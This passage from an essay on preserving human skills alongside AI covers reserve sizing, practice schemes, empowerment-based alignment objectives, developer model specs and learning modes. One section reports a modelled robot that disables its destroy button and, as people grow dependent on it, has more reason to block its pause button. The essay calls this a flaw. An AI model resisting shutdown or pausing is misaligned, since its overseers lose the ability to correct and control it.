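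The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that its objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, is already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks mathematicians can interpret AI's work collectively, as they do with that proof.

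Society doesn't need most research mathematicians as a backup for AI outages, because their work can wait until the AI is running again. It also needs fewer of them to catch errors, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, but this usually takes less skill than proving it.

The skills that remain are understanding and deciding which questions are worth asking. The Columbia mathematician Michael Harris writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. If so, AI can't do the work for people, just as one person can't exercise for another. But an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use a proof that nobody understands. How many mathematicians a country should pay for depends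 on how much it values understanding for its own sake and how many it needs to teach the next generation.

Conferences and journals could ask authors to show that they understand their work. For example, they could let authors use AI but require every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

Such a rule would take little time to apply and would leave authors free to use the best tools. It would be a weak test, though, because an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote. Unexpected questions from reviewers would reveal more but take far more of their time.

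### A test for a single skill

Anyone deciding whether to maintain a skill can ask how likely they are to need it, how much warning they would get, how much time and money upkeep and relearning would each take, and who could teach it. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Skill | Chance of need | Warning | Relearning | Upkeep | Teachers | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots by hand | Almost none | Years | An afternoon | Low | Any textbook | Nobody in particular |
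| Emergency repair of payment software | Moderate | Minutes | Weeks | Hours a week | Colleagues in practice | Someone on every shift |
| Vaginal breech birth | Near certain in a large hospital | Minutes | Years | High, because cases are rare | A few experts | Specialist teams, with basic training elsewhere |
| Research mathematics | High, if people value understanding | Years | Many years | Salaries | Research mathematicians | Enough people to teach the next generation |
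| Judging an argument | Constant | None | Unknown | Low | Parents and schools | Nearly everyone |

The first consideration is how much warning there would be before the skill was needed. If relearning it would take longer than that, only people already in practice could help. If there is enough time, the decision-maker can compare the cost of maintaining the skill with the expected cost of relearning it, as the engineer's company did.

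Whether a skill is worth keeping depends partly on who can still teach it, so the answer can change from one year to the next. A skill may be easy to relearn while ten experts are still working and nearly impossible to relearn after they retire. A profession should therefore reassess each skill well before its last good teachers leave, and find out whether other organisations are keeping it.

### How large should a trained reserve be?

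Suppose a country used to have 10,000 engineers who could trace faults in payment software by hand. It now keeps some of them in practice at $8,000 a year each, in case it has to give up AI for this work and needs all 10,000 again. If each skilled engineer trains one other person a year, who then teaches too, the number doubles every year. If the reserve is a fraction *r* of the original 10,000, rebuilding the full number takes log₂(1/*r*) years.

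| Reserve | Engineers | Upkeep per year | Years to full strength | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $80,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 100 | $800,000 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $8 million | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 10,000 | $80 million | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the total shortage over the recovery, assuming steady growth. A figure of 5.2 means the country loses as much engineering work as it would with no engineers for 5.2 years.

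The first few engineers kept in reserve are by far the best value. Suppose the country has a 1 percent chance each year of having to give up AI. Increasing the reserve from 0.1 to 1 percent is worthwhile if a year without any engineers would cost more than about $22 million. Going from 1 to 10 percent is worthwhile only if that year would cost more than about $225 million, and keeping everyone in practice only if it would cost more than about $3.6 billion.

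These times depend heavily on who can teach. If only the original reserve is good enough to train others, and each member trains one person a year, a 1 percent reserve needs 99 years and a 10 percent reserve needs nine. If trainees can also go on to teach, but training takes two years, the country needs double the original times, or 13.3 and 6.6 years. If the trainees are lapsed experts who relearn quickly, and each teacher could retrain four a year, the country would need only 2.9 or 1.4 years.

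In a real withdrawal, the government would want the same 100 reserve engineers both to repair software and to train their successors, so it would need to protect their teaching time from the first day. More teachers also don't help if trainees have too few cases to practise on, as the maternity hospitals found.

If a country needs 500 engineers by morning to handle an outage, a reserve of 100 is too small, however fast it is growing, while a reserve of 1,000 is enough.

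### Reserves, rotation, examinations and drills

An employer can preserve skills in several ways. The costs below are for a hypothetical team of twenty engineers who each work 250 days a year and get half as much done without AI.

| Measure | Arrangement | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Two engineers work without AI one day a week | 1.0% |
| Rotation | Everyone works without AI one week in ten | 5.0% |
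| Unaided examination | Everyone takes a one-day test each year | 0.4% |
| Drill | Everyone works without AI on four days a year | 0.8% |

However good AI becomes, these percentages can at most double, because an engineer who works without AI for a day can't lose more than that day's output.

The evidence for keeping a reserve of people with a skill comes from case studies. Specialist teams have revived vaginal breech birth in some hospitals, but an accounting firm that relied on one expert was in trouble when that person left. At least two people should therefore keep each skill, and a larger employer should spread its reserve across different sites.

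Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, in which people do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Rotation spreads practice most widely, but the evidence that it preserves skill is mixed. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists were in effect rotating, because they used AI for some patients and not for others. Unaided detection fell in Poland, perhaps for other reasons, but not in Japan. In simulations of mandatory practice, people had to do far more than a tenth of their work unaided to keep most of their skill, but those results depended on uncertain assumptions about learning and forgetting.

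Testing people without AI shows who has lost a skill, and taking the test also gives them practice. In Tatel's analysis, people kept their accuracy better if they had performed the task even once in an earlier test. Someone has to supervise the test, because about a third of the first group of programmers Shen and Tamkin told to work without AI used it anyway.

Drills test whether a team can work together without AI, which individual exams can't show. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that hold AI-free drills with similar ones that don't. The closest evidence is about individual skills, such as the finding that the Navy medics did better after a refresher session.

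None of these measures shows whether people stay alert while AI is running. To test that, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. An employer has to remove the planted errors before they do harm, and should avoid punishing people who miss them, because the threat of punishment might lead people to hunt for planted errors and neglect the rest.

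An employer who doesn't know whether its staff need occasional drills, more practice or a teacher could start with one unannounced drill without AI, on work that can safely wait. If the team copes, occasional drills may be enough. If it fails because a few people have forgotten a step, they need practice. If nobody can do the work, the employer should look for a teacher while there are still some to hire.

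## Should AI systems be aligned to preserve human competence?

Employers can set aside days for work without AI, but most people use AI without any planned practice. How much they then do themselves depends partly on whether the AI system returns finished work, gives a hint or prompts them to try first. Developers influence this when they choose an alignment target, which is what they train the system to aim for.

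### How helpful answers can erode a skill

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose the payment company's engineer asks an AI why transactions are failing. One answer contains the repaired code, and another tells her which file to look at. Most raters would prefer the repaired code, so training makes answers like it more common. The raters don't find out whether she can still trace a fault by herself a year later.

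She can lose the skill even if every repair is correct and exactly what she asked for, because each one replaces a little practice.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI that aims only at what people intend will tend to reduce their agency, meaning the range of worthwhile goals they can still choose and achieve. One reason it gives is that such an AI leaves the safety checks to people, who may not notice what they are losing. It cites psychological research in which people feel in control of things they don't control. Similarly, the Turkish students who practised with an open chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

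### Four possible targets

Suppose a trainee lawyer has a memo on a client's contract due the next morning and asks an AI system to write it. The system's response would depend on what it is aligned to do.

| Target | Likely response | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asks | Write the memo | Ignores what she may want to be able to do later |
| Do what she would endorse on reflection | Write this memo, then suggest that she draft the next one first | Somebody has to guess what she would endorse |
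| Protect her ability to act | Ask for her own outline before writing anything | May protect skills she doesn't want |
| Protect society's ability to do without AI | Depends on how many other lawyers can still write such memos | One conversation doesn't reveal that |

A lawyer a month from retirement who asks an AI system to write a memo probably wants only the memo, even on reflection. A trainee who asks for the same memo may also want to be able to write one herself in five years, in which case her request conflicts with her considered wishes. A system designed to protect her ability to act would make her practise even if she had thought about it and decided that she didn't care about learning the skill.

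Keeping society able to do without AI may require much less of her, or much more, depending on how many others have the skill. If a trained reserve of lawyers already keeps in practice, she can let the skill go without harming anyone else. If almost nobody can still write such a memo, society may want her to practise even though she gains little from it.

### Rewarding AI for what people can bring about

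Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed a way for an AI to help people without knowing what they want. They reward it for increasing a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, the empowerment of a state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*),

where *A* is a sequence of the person's actions, *S*′ is the state it leads to, and *I* is the information that the actions carry about that state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach eight has 3.

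The AI's total reward is its ordinary reward, such as points for avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight, *c*.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The AI could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. They compared it with systems that guessed the destination from the person's movements. These are the results of 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre.

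| Method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guess between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guess between two goals, neither of them right | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guess among all the spaces on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increase empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The systems that guessed the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the system no new information, so the block stayed there. Systems that increased the person's empowerment avoided this failure, but the person took longer to reach the goal. If a system can reliably infer what someone wants, helping with that directly works better.

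In a second test, 20 people shared the controls with an AI copilot in a game where they had to land a spacecraft. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that was also rewarded for empowerment. This copilot tended to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Preserving options helps people only if they can eventually use them, and this copilot kept the craft able to go almost anywhere but stopped the player from landing.

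Neither test measured unaided skill. The simulated person had no skill to lose, and the researchers didn't report how well the players landed alone after using each copilot.

Later researchers have made the method more practical. According to Heitzig and Potham, whose own proposal comes below, Myers and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate empowerment with learned representations of the world. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming, with an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a more conventional assistant 78 percent of the time. Making those decisions is probably better practice than routine typing, but people's preferences don't show whether they keep their skills.

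### Does the AI count as part of the person's ability?

Du and colleagues prefer AI that amplifies human abilities to AI that replaces them. They imagine a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry her to the other end. But if the robot carries her wherever she tells it to, she can reach just as many rooms as if it had cleared the way, so her empowerment stays high even as her legs get weaker.

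The same can happen to a programmer. Suppose she can produce 16 kinds of program with AI and 8 without it. She could spend the next two years with an agent that does all the work or with one that makes her do part of it.

| | Programs with AI | Empowerment with AI | Programs without AI | Empowerment without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 | 4 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| After two years with an agent that does everything | 64 | 6 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
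| After two years with an agent that makes her practise | 32 | 5 bits | 8 | 3 bits |

If the developer measures her empowerment only while AI is running, the agent that does everything scores higher, even though it leaves her able to do less by herself. Measuring it only without AI favors the other agent but ignores much of what she can do on an ordinary day. A sensible measure has to include both situations and state how likely each is.

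Let *s* be the chance that AI is unavailable when she needs to program. Her average empowerment is 6 − 5*s* bits with the first agent and 5 − 2*s* with the second, so practice gives her more empowerment only if AI is unavailable more than a third of the times she needs it, which is far more often than AI services fail.

An average that gives more weight to bad outcomes can reverse this result. Suppose the developer averages 1 divided by the number of programs she can produce, and prefers the agent with the lower average. Falling to 2 programs then counts for much more than rising from 32 to 64. On this measure, practice is better whenever *s* is above 4 percent. The developer's attitude to rare failures can therefore matter as much as their frequency.

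### Human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use an average of this cautious kind. They define a person's power as the effective number of goals she can reach, whether or not she currently wants them:

power = log₂ *X*, where *X* = Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*.

*V*(*g*) is the chance that she reaches goal *g* if she tries, and the sum covers all her possible goals. If the exponent *ζ* is 2, two goals she is certain to reach give *X* = 2, or 1 bit of power. Four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, give *X* = 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. The measure therefore rewards an AI for making people more likely to reach their goals, as well as for giving them more goals to choose from.

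The AI combines several people's power by adding up 1/*X* for everyone, and it tries to keep the total low. If two people have two options each, the total is 1. If one of them is left with only one option while the other gains a million, the total rises slightly above 1, so the AI should avoid that change. No gain to someone who already has a choice can make up for taking away another person's last choice.

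The measure also accounts for human error. A person facing a long menu may pick the wrong item, so the AI limits how many options it offers. The best number is about (e^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), where *β* measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With *ζ* = 2, someone who chooses correctly between two options 95 percent of the time (*β* = 3) should get about 19 options, while someone who does so 88 percent of the time (*β* = 2) should get about six.

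This formula could make a loss of skill worse. If relying on AI has weakened someone's judgement, the system will offer her fewer choices, and so less practice in choosing. Heitzig and Potham's framework can avoid this by letting *β* depend on circumstances, which gives the AI a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well. But the AI will have a reason to protect people's skills only if its model of the world includes the fact that people improve with practice and get worse without it.

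The researchers report only one experiment, in which a robot shared a small grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The researchers call for tests in large environments with real people.

### Preparing people for the AI's absence

The objective doesn't prevent dependence by itself. Heitzig and Potham suggest that developers could make the AI assume that it may one day start acting at random, or even against human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds a version in which the AI assumes that it may stop working at each step. With the discount factor of 0.99 in the paper's examples, the AI would assume a chance of stopping above 1 percent per step, which may be much higher than the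 real chance.

A robot that expects to stop working has a reason to unlock a door instead of holding it open, because people can still use an unlocked door after the robot stops. For the same reason, an AI that expects an outage should teach engineers to trace faults, provided that its model includes how people learn. Planning for outages this way makes sense, but Heitzig and Potham describe it in a few sentences of an appendix and haven't tested it.

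Dependence also affects whether people can switch the AI off. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press that button too often or estimates that they depend on the robot too much.

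In their example, a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working if it expects her to press it on fewer than about 1 in 11 occasions. If her unaided power fell to 50, the same equations would lower the limit to about 1 in 97. As people lose the ability to manage alone, an AI with this objective has more reason to stop them from pausing it, because a pause does them more harm.

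That is a serious flaw in an objective meant to protect human choice. A developer could fix it by making the pause button impossible for the AI to disable, whatever it calculates. The example is also a reason to keep people competent, because pausing a system is unsafe if they can't manage without it.

### A penalty for lost agency

Mitelut and colleagues would give agency its own term in the AI's objective. The AI would choose the action that maximises

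how well it satisfies the request + Σ *wᵢfᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is the value of each goal that people could still pursue afterwards. The weight *wᵢ* is 1 if the action leaves the value of that goal unchanged or raises it. If the action lowers the value, the designer sets a different weight as a penalty.

Mitelut and colleagues added the weights so that large gains in some goals couldn't justify the complete loss of others, but the formula doesn't prevent this. Suppose the engineer's ability to trace faults and her ability to direct agents are worth 10 each. If an AI then takes over all the tracing, the first falls to 0 and the second rises to 25, so the total goes from 20 to 25. The weights can heavily penalize a partial loss, but not a complete one, because any weight multiplied by 0 is 0.

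The designer can fix this by subtracting a multiple of the value lost. If the multiple is two, the engineer's loss of 10 counts as 20, the new total is 25 − 20 = 5, and the AI should leave her some of the tracing.

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated how an AI might narrow people's choices. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four options that were equally good in the long run. Random influences kept changing how much the person valued each option, but the person went on choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it judged best and raised how much the person valued it. Each increase was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet the person ended up choosing a single option.

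Such small pushes can matter because they add up, while random influences partly cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, random pushes of size 1 typically add up to about 100 in one direction or the other. Pushes of 0.005 add up to 50 if they always favour the same option.

The simulation models changing preferences, not lost skills, and the researchers assumed that a recommendation makes an option more valuable. But it shows a weakness in asking what people would endorse on reflection. Someone who has followed an AI's suggestions for years may sincerely endorse relying on it, partly because of those suggestions.

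An AI would need an enormous amount of computing to calculate how each action affects everyone's future goals. Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking actions against basic human rights as a practical substitute. This could rule out gross abuses, but human rights don't determine whether an accountant should still be able to reconcile a balance sheet.

### What developers tell their models

No leading developer is known to train its models to maximise empowerment. But they publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules concern reliance on AI.

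Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company accepts people relying on Claude for work they can't do themselves, such as a coding project, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. It distinguishes someone who only wants working code from someone who wants to learn to write it, and leaves Claude to judge from the conversation what the user would endorse.

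OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Announcing an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that AI should empower people to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". That protects people's freedom to use AI as they like, which is different from their ability to do without it. OpenAI has also added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance, but people can lose a skill such as report writing even if they aren't emotionally attached to a chatbot.

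The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, includes an example more directly about skill. A company has set up the model as a mathematics tutor that gives hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep tutoring. The company has decided that the pupil should practise, so the model only has to follow the company's instructions reliably.

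Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control ahead of capability and finishing the task, and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Such a rule could prevent the behaviour of Heitzig and Potham's robot. But a hospital gains little from being able to shut down its AI if its staff can't work without it.

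Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The closest to an independent test is *HumanAgencyBench* by Sturgeon and colleagues (2025), which scores chatbots on how well they support human agency, including whether they encourage learning. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. The models it tested are now old, and AI systems wrote the test questions and graded the replies. It also scored only the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone kept a skill as a result.

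### Is it paternalistic to protect a skill?

An adult who asks for an answer and gets a lesson has reason to be annoyed. She may know that she is letting a skill lapse, and she may be right to do so. A system that withholds the answer for her own good replaces her judgement with its developer's.

An AI with an objective based on human power could withhold a dangerous option from a person even if she is very unlikely to take it. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a robot can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it would end nearly all the others. With the values in the example, the robot hands it over only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million.

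Few people would object in that case. But an AI that treated every loss of skill as permanent might refuse ordinary help for the same reason. Most skills come back with practice, so overriding someone's wishes is much harder to justify. Developers should at least have evidence that a skill is hard to regain before their AI protects it against a person's wishes.

An AI can usually avoid paternalism by asking people what they want. For example, it can ask a trainee lawyer once whether she wants to learn to write memos herself, and then act on her answer. Offering practice after giving an answer is also less intrusive than withholding the answer until she has practised. The objection of paternalism is weakest when losing the skill would harm other people, as it might harm a surgeon's patients. But in that case the hospital has better grounds than a software company for insisting on practice.

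Most requests don't justify trying to preserve the user's skills. A tourist who wants to understand a menu doesn't need a lesson in Portuguese. Someone who asks ten questions a working day and spends an extra five minutes on each would lose more than four hours a week. A system that protects skills should therefore protect only the few that a person, school or employer has chosen.

On the other hand, a request for an answer doesn't always show a considered preference. The people in the experiment by Liu and colleagues who mainly asked for answers may have wanted only to finish. That doesn't mean they agreed to lose a skill, because people can't agree to a loss they don't see.

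### How would a developer measure skill?

A developer can collect ratings within seconds, but loss of skill may take months to appear, and then only when people work without the AI. If the developer trained a model on a substitute that is easier to measure, such as how many hints it gives, the model could learn to give useless hints. If the developer rewarded the model for users' quiz scores, it could learn to set easier quizzes.

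This is a good reason not to train on such a measure yet, but a developer could still use one to compare products. It could randomly assign volunteers to one of two versions of a model, then test everyone under supervision without AI three months later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 800 people to complete the study, or about 3,100 for a difference of 0.1. A company might not like the result, but one with hundreds of millions of users could easily find that many volunteers.

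The test would also have to cover skills that the developer did not use to train the model. Otherwise it might improve people's scores on fractions and miss a decline in their ability to write an argument.

### Who would choose the skills?

A company that decided for its users which skills to protect would have great influence over what people can do. It would have to choose whether its chatbot should encourage mental arithmetic, handwriting, programming or prayer. If several hundred million people used the chatbot, even a mild nudge could change how many of them practised each one.

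Heitzig and Potham try to avoid this choice by counting all possible goals equally. But they acknowledge that someone still has to specify the goals, and that some come in many more variations than others. Equal counting therefore favours the goals that the designer divided most finely. If the list contains fifty kinds of email and one kind of diagnosis, an AI that counts goals will put far more effort into email.

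Competition limits what any one company can do to preserve its users' skills. A chatbot that asks users to try a problem first will lose some customers to one that doesn't, and a student whose AI tutor withholds the answer can get it from a free rival. A law that covered all providers would remove this disadvantage, but it would also impose one view of which skills matter on every adult. A company loses fewer customers if it makes practice optional or sells it to schools and employers that want it.

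### Should schools, employers and the law do this instead?

Schools already decide what children should be able to do without help, and they test it, as England does with arithmetic. An employer knows which tasks can't wait for an outage to end. A professional body can find out how many of its members still have a skill, and a regulator can require everyone in a trade to practice, so that firms that pay for practice don't lose business to competitors that don't.

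An AI system has much less information. It has access to one conversation, which often doesn't show whether the user is a student or how she did in last month's exam. It can't tell whether she copied the last answer from another chatbot. If society needs a trained reserve of 100 engineers, the system can't determine from one conversation whether an engineer using it should be one of them.

Institutions should therefore choose most of the skills to preserve and test whether people have them, but they need developers' help. A school that wants its pupils to get hints instead of answers needs a system that keeps giving hints when a pupil argues with it. If a hospital wants its doctors to record their own diagnosis first, it needs software that hides the AI's answer until they do. Many adults also learn without a school or employer, and only the AI system is there when they decide whether to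 try something themselves.

Developers therefore have a narrower duty than preserving human competence in general. They should offer settings that protect practice, make sure their models follow those settings, and avoid training models to encourage reliance for its own sake. They should also publish what they learn about users' unaided skills, since schools and employers can't easily run such studies.

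### Defaults, learning modes and requirements

In a learning mode, the AI gives questions and hints instead of finished answers. OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT, called study mode, in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google offered similar modes the same year. Students could turn study mode off at any time.

Suppose 1,000 people use an AI for a task, and 200 of them would want to keep the ability to do it without the AI. The table compares four ways to offer a learning mode, using invented figures for how people would respond.

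| Arrangement | Assumption | Want practice and get it (of 200) | Don't want practice but get it (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off unless the user turns it on | 10% of those who want practice turn it on | 20 | 0 |
| On unless the user turns it off | 25% of those who want practice and 50% of the others turn it off | 150 | 400 |
| Ask everyone once | 90% choose the setting they want | 180 | 80 |
| Required for everyone | Nobody can turn it off | 200 | 800 |

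With these figures, asking once does better than either default. It would do worse if many people misjudged what they want, or chose the learning mode and later turned it off under a deadline. Developers could test this by comparing the arrangements, because they can count how many people switch.

They could also let users make their own settings harder to undo. The trainee lawyer might turn on a learning mode for memos and lock it until the end of the month, with an hour's delay if she wants to unlock it sooner. The delay would give her time to reconsider when she is merely impatient, but would rarely stop her from meeting a real deadline. The lock would be her decision, so it is much easier to defend than a rule that a company imposes.

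A learning mode that slows people down also has to teach them enough to be worth using. The guided tutor in Turkey avoided the open chatbot's harm but didn't raise exam scores.

Hard requirements suit places where someone also controls the other tools people could use. Examiners can keep every chatbot out of an exam hall, and instructors can switch off every automatic system in a flight simulator. A requirement in a single app is much weaker, since a person can open another one. It can also do harm in an emergency. An engineer whose payment system is failing needs the repair at once and can practise tracing faults the next day.
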